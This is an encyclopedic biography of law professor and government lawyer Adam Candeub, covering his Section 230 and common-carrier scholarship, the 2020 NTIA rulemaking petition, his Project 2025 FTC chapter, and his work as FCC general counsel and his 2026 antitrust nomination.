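# Adam Candeub: law professor, Commerce and Justice Department official, and general counsel of the FCC

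## Legal training, early practice and work as a law professor

Adam Candeub is an American law professor and government lawyer who specializes in communications, the internet and competition. He joined the law faculty of Michigan State University in 2004 and became general counsel of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), its chief legal officer, in January 2025. On 21 July 2026 President Donald Trump nominated him to be an assistant attorney general, according to the FCC's *Chairman Carr Congratulates Adam Candeub on Nomination* (2026). If the Senate confirms him, he would lead the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which enforces competition law. Jeremy Broggi, a partner at the law firm Wiley Rein, is succeeding him at the FCC, Langan reported on 1 December in *Jeremy Broggi Becomes FCC General Counsel* (2026).

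The FCC regulates broadcasting, telephone, cable and satellite communications in the United States. How much it can demand of a company depends largely on the company's legal category. The strictest requirements apply to common carriers, such as telephone companies, which must by law serve everyone on equal terms. A telephone company may not cut off a customer because it dislikes what the customer says on the line.

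A very different law applies to websites. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act. Under the first of its two main clauses, (c)(1), no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides, as quoted in CPI Antitrust Chronicle (2021). So someone libeled in a Facebook post can sue whoever wrote it, but not Facebook. The second clause, (c)(2), shields a service that, in good faith, restricts material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". Only (c)(2) mentions good faith, and much of Candeub's disagreement with the courts concerns this difference.

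The consumer welfare standard is a test of business conduct and mergers based on their harm to consumers, often measured by price. It is hard to apply to complaints about a social network that charges its users nothing, and Candeub's best-known proposal for such networks draws on the law of common carriers instead.

### Training and practice

Candeub's full name is David Adam Candeub, according to the *Questionnaire for Non-Judicial Nominees* he filed with the Senate. He graduated magna cum laude from both Yale and the University of Pennsylvania's law school. At Pennsylvania he was an articles editor of the law review and was elected to the Order of the Coif, an honour society for the top law graduates, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Adam Candeub*. He published an article on the Violence Against Women Act in 1994. Straight after law school he clerked for J. Clifford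 Wallace, chief judge of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Candeub then worked at two Washington law firms, as a corporate associate at Cleary, Gottlieb, Steen & Hamilton and, from 1998 to 2000, as a litigation associate at Jones, Day, Reavis & Pogue, according to Michigan State University's *Adam Candeub*. At Jones Day he worked in the issues and appeals practice, which argues points of law before higher courts.

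Candeub first worked at the FCC between his time at Jones Day and at Michigan State. ExpertFile's *Adam Candeub* lists him as an attorney-adviser in the Competitive Pricing Division of the Common Carrier Bureau and then in the Media Bureau. The bureau names narrow the dates a little, since the FCC dissolved the Common Carrier Bureau and created the Media Bureau in the same reorganisation, in March 2002. The pricing division dealt with what local telephone companies could charge other carriers to use their networks, while the Media Bureau handles broadcasting and cable. The profile credits him with work on "critical decisions in communications law" but names none of them, so his part in any particular order is hard to judge. The two jobs gave him practice with both of the FCC's traditional bargains, with telephone companies and with broadcasters and cable operators, on which he later built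 a theory.

He joined Michigan State in autumn 2004, as a tenured professor according to the FCC. His main fields there have been communications law and intellectual property, along with antitrust, administrative law and some criminal law. He also became director of the law school's Intellectual Property, Information and Communications Law Program and a fellow of the university's Institute of Public Utilities. He held a Fulbright fellowship at the University of Rijeka in Croatia and received an award from the Tilburg Law and Economics Center for research on search engines.

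Some of Candeub's scholarship from these years is about how the FCC works. *Whispering Into Princes' Ears*, which ExpertFile lists among his articles, is an empirical analysis of the private meetings that companies hold with commissioners and staff while a rule is pending. The FCC allows these meetings if the visitors file a letter listing who came and what they discussed. In 2017 he turned to network neutrality, the principle that a broadband provider should not block or slow traffic based on its source. The FCC had adopted it as a rule in 2015 by treating broadband providers as common carriers. Candeub called that order one of the most controversial regulations in recent memory and noted that it potentially reached the entire internet.

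### The regulatory bargain

In his best-known article, Candeub asks why Google or Twitter can't be common carriers if a broadband provider can. He presented it at a George Mason University roundtable in April 2019, issued it as a working paper that November (Candeub (2019), in *Common Carriage and Section 230*) and published it the next year in the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*. Candeub (2020), in *Bargaining for Free Speech*, starts from what he calls an "indefensible double standard": Comcast and Google both have the market power to discriminate among the people who depend on their networks, but Comcast faces possible network neutrality rules for it while Google has immunity from suit.

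His argument then turns to early modern England, where the law held innkeepers, ferrymen and others who took charge of people's goods to a stricter standard of liability than ordinary traders, because customers often had no choice of whom to deal with. Nineteenth-century courts reduced that liability but kept it above the ordinary level, and they required carriers not to discriminate between individuals or between messages. In return, carriers received protected monopolies, the right to take land for their routes, and immunity from certain kinds of suit. Candeub calls the privileges carrots and the duties sticks, and the exchange a "regulatory bargain". The idea of an exchange was not new, as his footnotes show. A federal appeals court had described common carriage in 1976 as "a sort of quid pro quo".

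Candeub thinks governments tolerate a monopolist carrier, and even help it, because it can supply a communications network open to everybody, which a competitive market would not. He finds the same deal in network neutrality and in the rules for cable and broadcasting. His account differs from the usual view, which treats rules for carriers as a kind of antitrust law applied in advance to curb a monopolist's prices.

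Candeub sees a similar bargain in Section 230, but a lopsided one. In 1996 Congress wanted early online services such as AOL and CompuServe to limit pornography without stifling discussion, so it gave them relief from liability and asked for very little in return. As an example, Candeub notes that a newspaper can be held liable for printing a libellous letter to the editor, but not for hosting the same letter on its online forum. He argues that the public is entitled to renegotiate now that the young companies of 1996 have become "dominant global communications hubs". Under his proposal, platforms would accept a "mild anti-discrimination requirement" and would be encouraged to give users tools to block whatever they personally find objectionable.

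The comparison is strongest on the imbalance between websites' freedom and their liability. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes how American law used to divide communications businesses into publishers, distributors and conduits. A newspaper chose what to print and was liable for all of it. A bookshop was liable only for what it knew or should have known about. A telephone company chose nothing and was liable for almost nothing. Section 230 gave websites roughly the telephone company's immunity and the newspaper's freedom to choose, which a critic could find generous without sharing Candeub's politics.

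But in a bargain both sides normally consent, and here the duty comes a quarter century after the privilege. Congress could have attached a non-discrimination rule in 1996 but did not. Elsewhere in the Communications Decency Act, it even wrote that nothing in that part of the law should be construed to treat interactive computer services as common carriers. The bargain theory is therefore a much better argument for passing a new statute than for reading a non-discrimination duty into the existing one.

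Other scholars have criticized the analogy itself. Bridy (2018) had offered a reason for the double standard before Candeub attacked it. She argued that American law regulates the internet by layers. Common carriage suits the companies that run the wires because they carry traffic without regard to its content, while the services on top deal in content and receive safe harbours from liability. Reid (2024) doubts that common carriage is a stable concept that can be extended. He finds the category of "common carriers" incoherent, whether defined by a company's characteristics or by statute, and sees no more unity in the duties attached to it. If he is right, calling Twitter a common carrier does not justify any particular duty, and each one proposed needs its own defence.

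A contributor to AEI's *Should Platforms Be Treated as Common Carriers* (2022) supported Candeub's side, arguing that the carriers' non-discrimination rule can apply to the content of speech, although it developed as economic regulation. Volokh (2021), who thanked Candeub among others for help, took the analogy between platforms and common carriers seriously but distinguished between platform functions such as hosting, recommendation and conversation. A duty to host a speaker's page is fairly close to a telephone company's duty, but telephone companies do nothing like recommending the page to strangers. Blaszczyk (2024), in *Section 230 Reform, Liberalism, and Their Discontents*, criticizes the whole reform movement more harshly and accuses both right and left of wanting to control online speech for their own ends.

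### Removing users, and the suits against Twitter

Besides proposing a new deal, Candeub argues that courts have misread the existing one. This argument requires no new law, and he developed it further in *Reading Section 230 as Written* (2021). Clause (c)(1), he points out, bars treating a service as the publisher or speaker of someone else's words, as a libel suit does when it tries to hold a platform liable for what a third party wrote. A user whose account Twitter has closed is complaining about Twitter's own conduct, such as breaking a contract or misleading its customers, rather than a third party's words. Congress wrote (c)(2) to cover removals, on the condition that they are made in good faith. That condition would have almost no effect if (c)(1) already protected every removal, honest or not.

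Courts have mostly disagreed, tracing their reading to *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 decision by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit. An anonymous prankster had posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in them. Zeran sued AOL for being slow to take the advertisements down. The court held that (c)(1) bars any suit over a publisher's traditional editorial functions, "such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content". It worried that if every complaint exposed a service to liability, the service would delete whatever anyone complained about.

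Zeran wanted material removed, but later courts applied the word "withdraw" from his case to people who wanted material restored. That was an extension, and Candeub is right to press the point. The standard answer to his argument about good faith comes from *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), in which the Ninth Circuit said that (c)(2) still has a use because it protects services that helped create the material and so cannot rely on (c)(1). But it is unclear why Congress would have written a good-faith test with only those services in mind. At least one court has sided with the narrower reading of (c)(1). In *e-ventures v. Google* (2017), a dispute over delisted websites, a federal judge in Florida refused to read (c)(1) so broadly that it made (c)(2) redundant, though Google still won under the First Amendment.

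Candeub also pursued the point in court. He disclosed in the Yale article that he had been co-counsel in suits against Twitter "concerning its duty not to discriminate". The article is partly advocacy, so its treatment of the case law deserves the same caution as a legal brief.

The plaintiff in *Taylor v. Twitter* was Jared Taylor, a white nationalist who runs the magazine *American Renaissance*. Twitter closed his account and the magazine's in December 2017 under a new policy on violent extremist groups. Taylor denied any link to violence and sued in San Francisco in February 2018. He relied on California's civil rights law for businesses, its unfair competition law, and the free-speech clause of its constitution, which in some circumstances binds private owners of public places. In June 2018, Judge Harold Kahn let the unfair competition claim go forward. Twitter petitioned the state Court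 of Appeal, which told the trial court that August that Section 230 barred the claim, and Taylor lost the case.

*Murphy v. Twitter* was a cleaner test of the theory because it rested on promises. Meghan Murphy, a Canadian feminist writer, lost her account in November 2018 over posts about transgender women, including one that said "Men aren't women". Twitter had recently added a ban on misgendering to its hateful conduct policy. Murphy's suit, filed in February 2019, alleged that Twitter had changed its rules without the notice it had promised and applied them to her retroactively. She claimed breach of contract, promissory estoppel (reliance on a promise to one's detriment) and unfair competition, and sought an order restoring her account. The trial court dismissed the case under (c)(1), and the Court of Appeal affirmed in January 2021. The judges reasoned that all her claims, however labelled,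 challenged Twitter's decision not to carry her posts, which is a publisher's decision. They followed *Barnes* in rejecting the argument that this reading makes (c)(2) redundant.

The narrow reading of (c)(1) had failed in both of Candeub's cases by early 2021. The Commerce Department had also included it in its 2020 petition to the FCC.

### Before the Supreme Court

The common-carrier argument fared better with Justice Clarence Thomas. *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute* concerned whether Trump, as president, could block his critics on Twitter. In April 2021, the Supreme Court vacated the lower court's ruling as moot because Trump had left office. Thomas agreed and wrote separately about the power of the platforms. He cited *Bargaining for Free Speech* for the rule that carriers must serve all comers, and for the history of governments granting carriers favours in return. He also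 restated the article's central complaint that Congress had given platforms "immunity from certain types of suits", a phrase he took from Candeub, without imposing matching duties such as non-discrimination. In a footnote, he added that some courts had misconstrued Section 230 to protect removals made in bad faith.

Candeub's biographies emphasize such citations. The one at the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, lists the Supreme Court among the courts that "have cited and relied upon his work" (the society notes that speakers usually supply these texts themselves). That claim is too strong for *Knight*. Thomas wrote alone in a moot case, and his opinion binds no court. It mattered more as a signal to state legislators that at least one justice would listen.

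Florida and Texas both passed laws in 2021 restricting how large platforms moderate users' posts, and both defended them partly by comparing platforms to common carriers. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the analogy in 2022. It observed that platforms had never offered to carry everyone on equal terms, since users had always had to accept their rules. Months later the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law, and Judge Andrew Oldham's opinion drew at length on the history of common carriers.

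The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* and vacated both judgments in July 2024, because neither lower court had examined the full range of services that the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, added that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts for a feed under its own content standards, as Facebook does with its News Feed. The First Amendment protects that activity, and a state may not interfere with it merely to get a better balance of views. This reasoning is the most serious obstacle to Candeub's proposal so far. It would limit a new statute as much as an old one, and even a "mild" duty not to discriminate would conflict with it if applied to a curated feed.

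Kagan did not decide how the same principle applies to direct messages or to feeds that respond only to a user's own behaviour, the services that look most like a telephone line. She also did not address the common-carrier argument. Justice Samuel Alito called that failure conspicuous in an opinion that Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch joined.

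## Commerce and Justice posts, and policy work between administrations

In April 2020, while Meghan Murphy's appeal against Twitter was still before the California courts, Candeub took leave from Michigan State to join the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications policy. NTIA cannot regulate websites or telephone companies, but it can file a petition for rulemaking, a formal request that the FCC begin writing a rule. That July, it asked the FCC to adopt much the same reading of Section 230 that Candeub was urging on the courts.

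### Titles and dates

Sources differ on his title at NTIA. PLI, which runs courses for lawyers, listed him as a deputy assistant secretary of commerce "performing the delegated duties" of the assistant secretary, who heads NTIA. He signed an official filing that September as "Acting Assistant Secretary". Broadband Breakfast, in *Chairman Carr Adds to FCC's Senior Staff* (2025), called him simply assistant secretary, though that post requires Senate confirmation, which he never had. Candeub also first told the Senate that he had been acting assistant secretary from August to December 2020. He corrected this in a letter of 4 August 2026, writing that nobody had ever named him acting assistant secretary and that he was legally a deputy "performing the non-exclusive duties" of the post.

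The odd wording comes from the law on vacancies, which generally lets an acting official serve for only 210 days. NTIA's last Senate-confirmed head, David Redl, had left in May 2019. By 2020 a deputy could run the agency and use any power that the law did not reserve to the assistant secretary, but could not take the acting title. So Candeub was a deputy throughout his time at NTIA, and from August he also ran it.

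By his own account, he moved to the Justice Department as deputy associate attorney general in December 2020 and stayed until January 2021. The exact day is unclear. The post was a political appointment that needed no confirmation, according to the Benton Institute's *Appointee who led Trump's tech crackdown tapped for top DOJ role*.

### The executive order and the petition

On 26 May 2020 Twitter attached a fact-checking label to Trump's posts about postal voting. Two days later Trump signed an executive order on "Preventing Online Censorship". Because the FCC is an independent agency, he told the Commerce Department to have NTIA ask the FCC, within 60 days, for new rules on how to interpret Section 230. As the law firm DLA Piper (2020) explained, NTIA was to ask how Section 230(c)(1) and (c)(2) fit together and when a removal is not "taken in good faith". It could also add anything else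 it thought necessary. NTIA filed on 27 July, the last day.

Douglas Kinkoph, who was then running NTIA, signed the petition. Candeub's share of the drafting is uncertain. Semafor calls him "an architect" of the effort, and the Benton Institute's *Roddy Takes Helm of NTIA in Trump's Final Days* refers to "his petition", which a colleague, Carolyn Roddy, helped him usher through. The petition's main legal argument also suggests his involvement, since it is the one he makes in his articles. He also signed NTIA's reply to its critics.

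NTIA's *Petition for Rulemaking of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2020) argued that the liability rules of 1996 suited scattered bulletin boards better than a few dominant platforms. It added that artificial intelligence and automated text analysis now let platforms review millions of posts cheaply. That is a better argument for making platforms liable for what they leave up, which NTIA mostly did not propose, than for exposing them to suits over what they take down. NTIA conceded that there were few empirical studies of political bias, the grievance behind the order.

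Under the proposed rules, (c)(1) would protect a platform only when somebody sued it for failing to remove a post. Removals would depend on (c)(2) alone, and NTIA wanted to narrow that clause as well. "Otherwise objectionable" would cover only material similar in type to the obscene, violent or harassing material that the statute lists. A removal would count as made in good faith only if the platform:

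- followed published terms that stated its criteria plainly and in detail;
- reasonably believed that the post fell into one of the statute's categories;
- gave no pretextual reason and did not deliberately leave similar posts up;
- gave the user timely notice and a chance to respond, except where it suspected a crime or feared physical harm.

Suppose a platform deleted a post claiming that vaccines contain microchips. Most courts would dismiss the author's suit quickly under (c)(1). Under NTIA's rules, (c)(1) would not apply, and (c)(2) probably wouldn't either, because a false medical claim is not much like obscenity or harassment. The author might still lose, since the platform's terms of service could allow the deletion. But the platform would have to pay to defend the case on its merits, and much of Section 230's effect is to spare websites that expense.

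Another NTIA rule would have made a service share responsibility for a user's post if it altered the post, commented on it or presented it "with a reasonably discernible viewpoint". This seems aimed at labels like the one on Trump's posts. Twitter was already responsible for the words of its own label, but the rule, read literally, might have made it responsible for the labelled post too, so that correcting a libel would be riskier than ignoring it.

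NTIA also wanted platforms to disclose how they moderate, promote and curate content, much as broadband companies already had to disclose how they manage their networks.

### The dispute over the FCC's authority

Many critics thought the FCC had no power to do any of this. Section 230 gives the agency no role, and it declares a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Its co-author, Representative Chris Cox, told the House in 1995 that he did not want a "Federal Computer Commission". Access Now (2020), a digital rights group, argued that the debate belonged in Congress. From the right, the National Taxpayers Union made the same point in *FCC Should Reject NTIA Request to Gut Section 230*, objecting to regulatory overreach in place of legislation.

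Candeub answered on 17 September in NTIA's *Reply Comments* (2020). Congress had placed Section 230 inside the Communications Act of 1934, and section 201(b) of that act lets the FCC make rules "necessary in the public interest" to carry it out. The Supreme Court had applied this power to later additions to the act in cases on local telephone competition (1999) and siting mobile phone masts (2013), even though the mast provision gave the FCC no express role. Those precedents make his position respectable, but they concern telephone networks, which the FCC had regulated for decades. It had never regulated what websites do with their users' posts.

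He also argued that court rulings did not bind the FCC where the statute was ambiguous. That was a fair account of the law in 2020, when judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading. The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Judges reviewing a similar rule today would interpret the statute themselves, and most of them have already rejected his reading.

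### Free speech and practical objections

Access Now called the petition "an unconstitutional ploy to silence the president's critics". NTIA replied that immunity is a benefit that newspapers do without, and that a platform could still remove any post for any reason, subject to ordinary contract and fraud law. Candeub's best precedent was a 1959 case in which the Supreme Court protected a broadcaster from libel suits over candidates' speeches that the law required it to air. But broadcasters have weaker First Amendment rights than websites, so the case gives him only limited support.

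NTIA also denied that it was imposing any duty not to discriminate, which is true in a narrow sense. A platform could still have deleted one post and deliberately left up a "similarly situated" one, but it would have lost its immunity for doing so. Candeub had proposed this exchange in *Bargaining for Free Speech*, but there he asked the public to renegotiate the terms, whereas here an agency would have changed them by interpretation.

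Other objections concerned the proposed rules' effects. MMTC (2020), which promotes diversity in media and telecommunications, warned that they would discourage even-handed moderation, threaten small companies and expose marginalized people to more hate speech. Engine (2020), which speaks for start-ups, complained that NTIA had overlooked thousands of smaller and newer services. The technology trade association CTA called the petition "as dangerous as it is legally flawed". The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2020), which is known for fighting government overreach, also urged the FCC to reject it, so the opposition was not entirely partisan.

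Some critics had predicted too much moderation and others too little, and NTIA took this contradiction as a sign that neither fear had much basis. But both could come true, because a large platform might delete more posts to avoid liability for whatever its algorithm promoted, while a small one that could not afford to defend its removals might stop moderating.

### How the effort ended

The dispute also affected the FCC's membership. Michael O'Rielly, a Republican commissioner, publicly voiced doubts about regulating online speech in late July 2020, and within days Trump withdrew his nomination for another term. Trump chose Nathan Simington, one of Candeub's advisers at NTIA, for the seat, and the Senate confirmed him in December.

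On 15 October 2020 Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, announced that he would start a rulemaking to clarify Section 230. He said the agency's general counsel had told him the FCC had the authority to do so. Pai did not commit to NTIA's text and never published a draft of his own. An agency normally has to propose a rule, take comments and vote on a final version, which left too little time once Trump had lost the election. Pai said in January 2021 that he would not go ahead, and left office on 20 January. President Joe Biden revoked the executive order that May. In 2024 Candeub told Politico that he was "certainly hoping" Trump would revive the project, Semafor reported.

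### At the Justice Department

Public documents record very little of what Candeub did at Justice. The associate attorney general is the department's third-ranking official and supervises much of its civil work, including the Antitrust Division, so his post placed him close to the division Trump later nominated him to lead. But none of the ten most significant cases he listed for the Senate, and nothing in his long lists of speeches and articles, comes from his weeks at Justice, so the title is weak evidence of experience in antitrust enforcement.

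### State laws on children and the internet

In March 2021, Candeub became a senior fellow at the Center for Renewing America, a new think tank founded by Russell Vought, who had been Trump's budget director. By August he was teaching at Michigan State again. He kept both posts until January 2025.

He began at the center with a primer on repealing Section 230, but soon turned from political speech to protecting children. In December 2021 he published a paper on how states could restrict children's access to pornography. In 2022 he published proposals with the Institute for Family Studies and the Ethics and Public Policy Center for protecting teenagers on social media, and in 2023 model legislation on age verification. A working paper from July 2023 touches on artificial intelligence. Its web address refers to a "proof of humanity" regime, a way to show that a user is a person, for an "AI-driven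 internet".

Candeub told the Senate that he also drafted bills and lobbied "numerous state legislatures" for age-verification laws covering social media and pornography sites. He did not name the states, so it is hard to tell which laws he influenced. He testified in Ohio in January 2022 on a bill about social media censorship, and in February 2024 he urged Utah, in the *Deseret News*, not to retreat from its social media law.

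The pornography laws have done well in court. Texas requires sites with a substantial amount of sexual material to check that visitors are adults. Candeub was counsel of record for a group of scholars who supported the law before the Supreme Court, which upheld it six to three in June 2025. But federal judges blocked laws requiring age checks for social media in Arkansas, Ohio and Utah in 2023 and 2024. The difference is unsurprising because states may keep sexual material that is obscene for minors away from them, but minors have a right to read and write most of what appears on social media.

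Candeub also filed a Supreme Court brief for the journalists behind the "Twitter Files" in *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal pressure on platforms to remove posts. The Court ruled in 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction and sent the case back to the lower courts. In another brief that year, he supported employees challenging Michigan State's COVID-19 vaccine mandate, but the Court declined to hear the case.

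### The Project 2025 chapter

Candeub wrote the chapter on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in Project 2025, the policy programme for a Republican president that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published in 2023. The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department and also polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Candeub drew on contributors who disagreed with one another, and the chapter often follows a proposal with other conservatives' objections.

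In *Federal Trade Commission*, Candeub writes that antitrust law can combat dominant firms' "baleful effects on democratic institutions such as free ...". He keeps the consumer welfare standard as the FTC's guide but would expand it beyond price "in appropriate situations and with strong evidence". He does not say what would count as strong evidence that a merger harms free speech, the difficulty that led many lawyers to prefer to focus on prices.

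Candeub is more cautious about large technology firms than his reputation suggests. He proposes no break-ups and admits that the policy implications "are not clear". He writes that the firms have been very innovative, with little evidence of the usual harms to consumers, but that their services are free, so models based on price may not capture what they do. His main example is the FTC's decision in 2013 not to sue Google. The agency's economists had expected limited growth in advertising that tracks users across the web, and had expected Microsoft, Mozilla or Amazon to compete with Google in mobile search. They were wrong on both counts. Candeub concludes that failing to act against a monopoly can do lasting damage, so "a more proactive approach may be warranted". He also wants the FTC to work more closely with state attorneys general and to consider returning power to its regional offices.

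His proposals on children are firmer. The federal children's privacy law protects only those under 13, and general-audience services must comply only when they actually know that a user is a child. Candeub proposes that the FTC instead use its general power over unfair practices to bring proceedings against platforms that make contracts with minors without parental consent. He does not work through the legal test for unfairness, which requires the FTC to show substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. He includes other conservatives' warning that age verification would mean collecting more personal data, which is an objection to the laws he was promoting in the states.

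He cites a study on the harm of social media by the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues, which NTIA seems to have dismissed in a document he signed in 2020. An opponent of the petition had used Allcott's work to help estimate the petition's economic cost, and NTIA answered that it was unclear how laboratory results applied to real behaviour.

Candeub does not recommend abolishing the FTC, though one of the chapter's headings is about whether it should "even continue to exist". He thinks *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that let Congress protect FTC commissioners from being fired at will, is "ripe for revisiting". He argues that until the administrative state shrinks, conservatives "cannot unilaterally disarm" and should use its power for their own agenda. For example, he suggests a task force to investigate whether companies use environmental and diversity commitments as a cover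 for fixing prices or cutting output. He also suggests treating it as an unfair practice when certain powerful, heavily regulated companies refuse customers for political reasons, an idea similar to a common carrier's duty to serve everyone.

The Fulcrum found much of the approach to large companies sensible but noted that it mimicked what the FTC was already doing under Biden, such as suing Amazon alongside 17 states. Candeub described himself to Politico in 2024 as "somewhat populist" and complained of the courts' "obsession" with price, according to The Capitol Forum's *FCC General Counsel Candeub Emerges as Leading Contender for Top DOJ Antitrust*.

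### Reaction at Michigan State

The chapter drew little notice on campus until the summer of 2024, when Project 2025 became an election issue. The State News, the student newspaper, described Candeub's proposals as comparatively mild in *An MSU professor's involvement in Project 2025 is turning heads* (2024). Students objected mainly to the people he associated with. The head of an LGBTQ law students' group called it "demoralizing" that a professor whose classes they might have to take had joined a project that threatened their civil rights. The group did not want the university to punish him, though, and Keith Whittington, a Yale law professor, said academic freedom protected the work. Torence Witherspoon, president of the Student Bar Association, had taken Candeub's criminal law class and thought him a fair teacher.

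Candeub declined an interview, saying that strangers had sent him "hostile and threatening emails". He had told another outlet, Bridge Michigan, that critics were latching on to a few things in the document and that people should read it for themselves. In September 2024 the Student Bar Association passed a resolution denouncing his involvement and urging him to disavow many of the plan's ideals.

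The State News later obtained some of Candeub's university emails through a public records request. It reported on them in *MSU professor who called 2020 election 'crooked' to be top FCC lawyer* (2025), a week after Brendan Carr, the FCC's new chairman, announced Candeub's appointment. When a colleague shared an article arguing that the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 disqualified Trump from another term, Candeub answered, "There was no insurrection." He said a demonstration against "a crooked election" had got out of hand. In August 2023, when a university press officer passed on an interview request about Trump's indictment in Georgia, Candeub offered to tell anyone interested that the indictment was "bullshit".

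Candeub gave no evidence in these private messages for calling the election crooked. When The State News asked him for an interview, he replied that the FCC had to arrange interviews with its employees, but the agency did not answer the paper's repeated requests. He therefore did not defend or withdraw the remark at the time. Senators returned to the 2020 election when they considered his nomination in 2026.

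## General counsel of the FCC from 2025

On 3 February 2025 Semafor reported that Candeub would become the FCC's general counsel. Brendan Carr, whom Trump had made chairman two weeks earlier, confirmed it by email. He praised Candeub for having "fought fearlessly against Big Tech censorship" and for his work as a telecommunications litigator and academic. The FCC announced the appointment the next day, along with a new head for its Space Bureau. Carr said in the announcement that his new staff would help the agency promote free speech and economic opportunity (Jamison, 2025, *FCC Names Adam Candeub, Jay Schwarz to Key Positions*).

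In his Project 2025 chapter on the FCC, Carr had called for an order reading Section 230 more narrowly than the courts do. So the new chairman and his general counsel agreed on the subject for which Candeub was best known. Semafor took the appointment as a sign that technology executives had gained little by donating to Trump's inauguration and attending it. It also cited the law professor Ilya Somin, a critic of Candeub's approach, who thought the government should enforce the First Amendment rather than answer one kind of coercion with another.

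Sources differ slightly on when Candeub started. The FCC later dated his service from January 2025, as do Larkin (2026), in *Trump Nominates FCC Lawyer Adam Candeub to Head Antitrust Division at Justice*, and most trade reports. Candeub told the Senate that he began in February, and The Capitol Forum also gives that month. He left Michigan State in January, so he may have started in the last days of that month, before the announcement.

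He was never "acting" general counsel. Radio World's *Carr Names More Staff* reported simply that he "becomes general counsel", and the FCC's website gave him the full title later in February. The confusion probably comes from his disputed title at NTIA. (The FCC's announcement also put his move there in 2019, a year too early.)

### What the general counsel does

According to the FCC (2025), the general counsel gives legal advice to the Commission and its bureaus and represents the Commission in federal court. The office also recommends decisions in adjudications, which are disputes between particular parties, and handles various internal legal matters.

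The general counsel has no vote. The commissioners vote on rules, large fines and mergers, or delegate the decision to bureau staff. The chairman sets the agenda and directs the staff. The general counsel can warn the chairman that a proposed order is unlawful, but if the chairman goes ahead anyway, the general counsel has to defend it in court. He also takes over cases from the terms of earlier chairmen.

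Legal advice inside an agency is usually confidential, so the public record of Candeub's tenure covers his litigation fairly well but includes little of his advice.

### Cases

Six of the ten most significant cases Candeub listed for the Senate come from his time as general counsel, though he counted the two halves of one dispute separately. He said his role in most of them was supervising the FCC's defence.

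The biggest win was *FCC v. AT&T*. In April 2024 the FCC had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect their customers' location data. Candeub defended the fines, although Carr, by then the chairman, had voted against them as a commissioner in the minority.

If a company refuses to pay an FCC fine, the Justice Department has to sue to collect it, and the company can have a jury trial in which the court considers the facts afresh. If the company pays, it can go straight to an appeals court, but it gets no jury. AT&T and Verizon both paid and then argued that the FCC had violated their Seventh Amendment right to a jury. The Fifth Circuit agreed with AT&T, while the Second Circuit rejected Verizon's version of the argument.

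On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that an FCC fine does not take effect by itself, because the government must still win a new trial to collect it. The ruling preserved the FCC's usual way of punishing companies, but it also made clear that a company can ignore a fine until the government sues. Candeub, who has never argued before the Supreme Court, directed the FCC's side together with the solicitor general, who represents the government there.

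In November 2025, Candeub argued a case before the D.C. Circuit about radio frequencies around 4.9 GHz, which the FCC sets aside for police, fire and ambulance services. In October 2024 the FCC had decided to license a single national manager for the band and let it share unassigned frequencies with FirstNet, the federal network for emergency services. One group of challengers complained that the order did not move spectrum to FirstNet fast enough, while another argued that the FCC had no power to give a federal body access. The court had refused to suspend the order in March 2025, and it had not ruled on the case when Candeub answered the Senate's questions in the summer of 2026. He told senators that he had appeared in court "infrequently" over his career.

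In *Consumers' Research*, a conservative group argued that Congress had given the FCC too much power to set the charge that telephone companies pay into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Supreme Court upheld the system in June 2025, and the case went back to the Fifth Circuit. The FCC told that court it had nothing left to do except deny the challenge, and Candeub credits himself only with that position.

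In 2024, a year before he joined the agency, Candeub filed a brief in the Fifth Circuit opposing the FCC's decision to use the same fund to pay for Wi-Fi on school buses. The FCC under Carr ended those payments in September 2025. Candeub's office would normally have advised on such a reversal, but no public document describes what he contributed.

The last of these cases involves Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. Its products are on the FCC's list of communications equipment that the government considers a national security risk. The company went to the D.C. Circuit in December 2025, arguing that the FCC may not withdraw or restrict approvals it has already granted. The FCC replied that Hikvision lacked standing to sue and that two statutes gave the agency that power. The court had not decided by July 2026.

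Candeub had written in Project 2025 about conservatives using the administrative state until they could shrink it. In court, however, he mostly did what any general counsel would have done and defended the FCC's powers against companies and activists who wanted to reduce them.

### Section 230, public talks and artificial intelligence

None of the six FCC cases concerns Section 230. The FCC does not appear to have adopted the narrower reading of the law that NTIA requested in 2020, even though Candeub and Carr both wanted it. Before his appointment, Candeub told Politico that the project "has nothing to do with being anyone's censor" and would merely apply the ordinary rules of liability to platforms. The FCC would have needed a majority vote to adopt that reading, and after *Loper Bright* the courts would not have had to defer to it. An order would therefore have been legally weak, though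 it could still have put political pressure on the platforms.

Candeub continued to speak on the subject, taking part in a February 2026 debate called "Section 230 in the Algorithmic Age", which the Federalist Society lists among his events. He also spoke on age verification at the Heritage Foundation, on the division of power between the federal government and the states, and on competition in video. In May 2026 he spoke to communications lawyers about the job of an agency general counsel.

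He also continued to publish. In July 2026 the Heritage Foundation issued his paper on restoring obscenity regulation "in an Internet Age", and The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, ran a shorter version with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily the FCC's. Without the note, readers could easily have taken the article for agency policy, because the FCC enforces the ban on obscene broadcasts, though it has no comparable power over websites.

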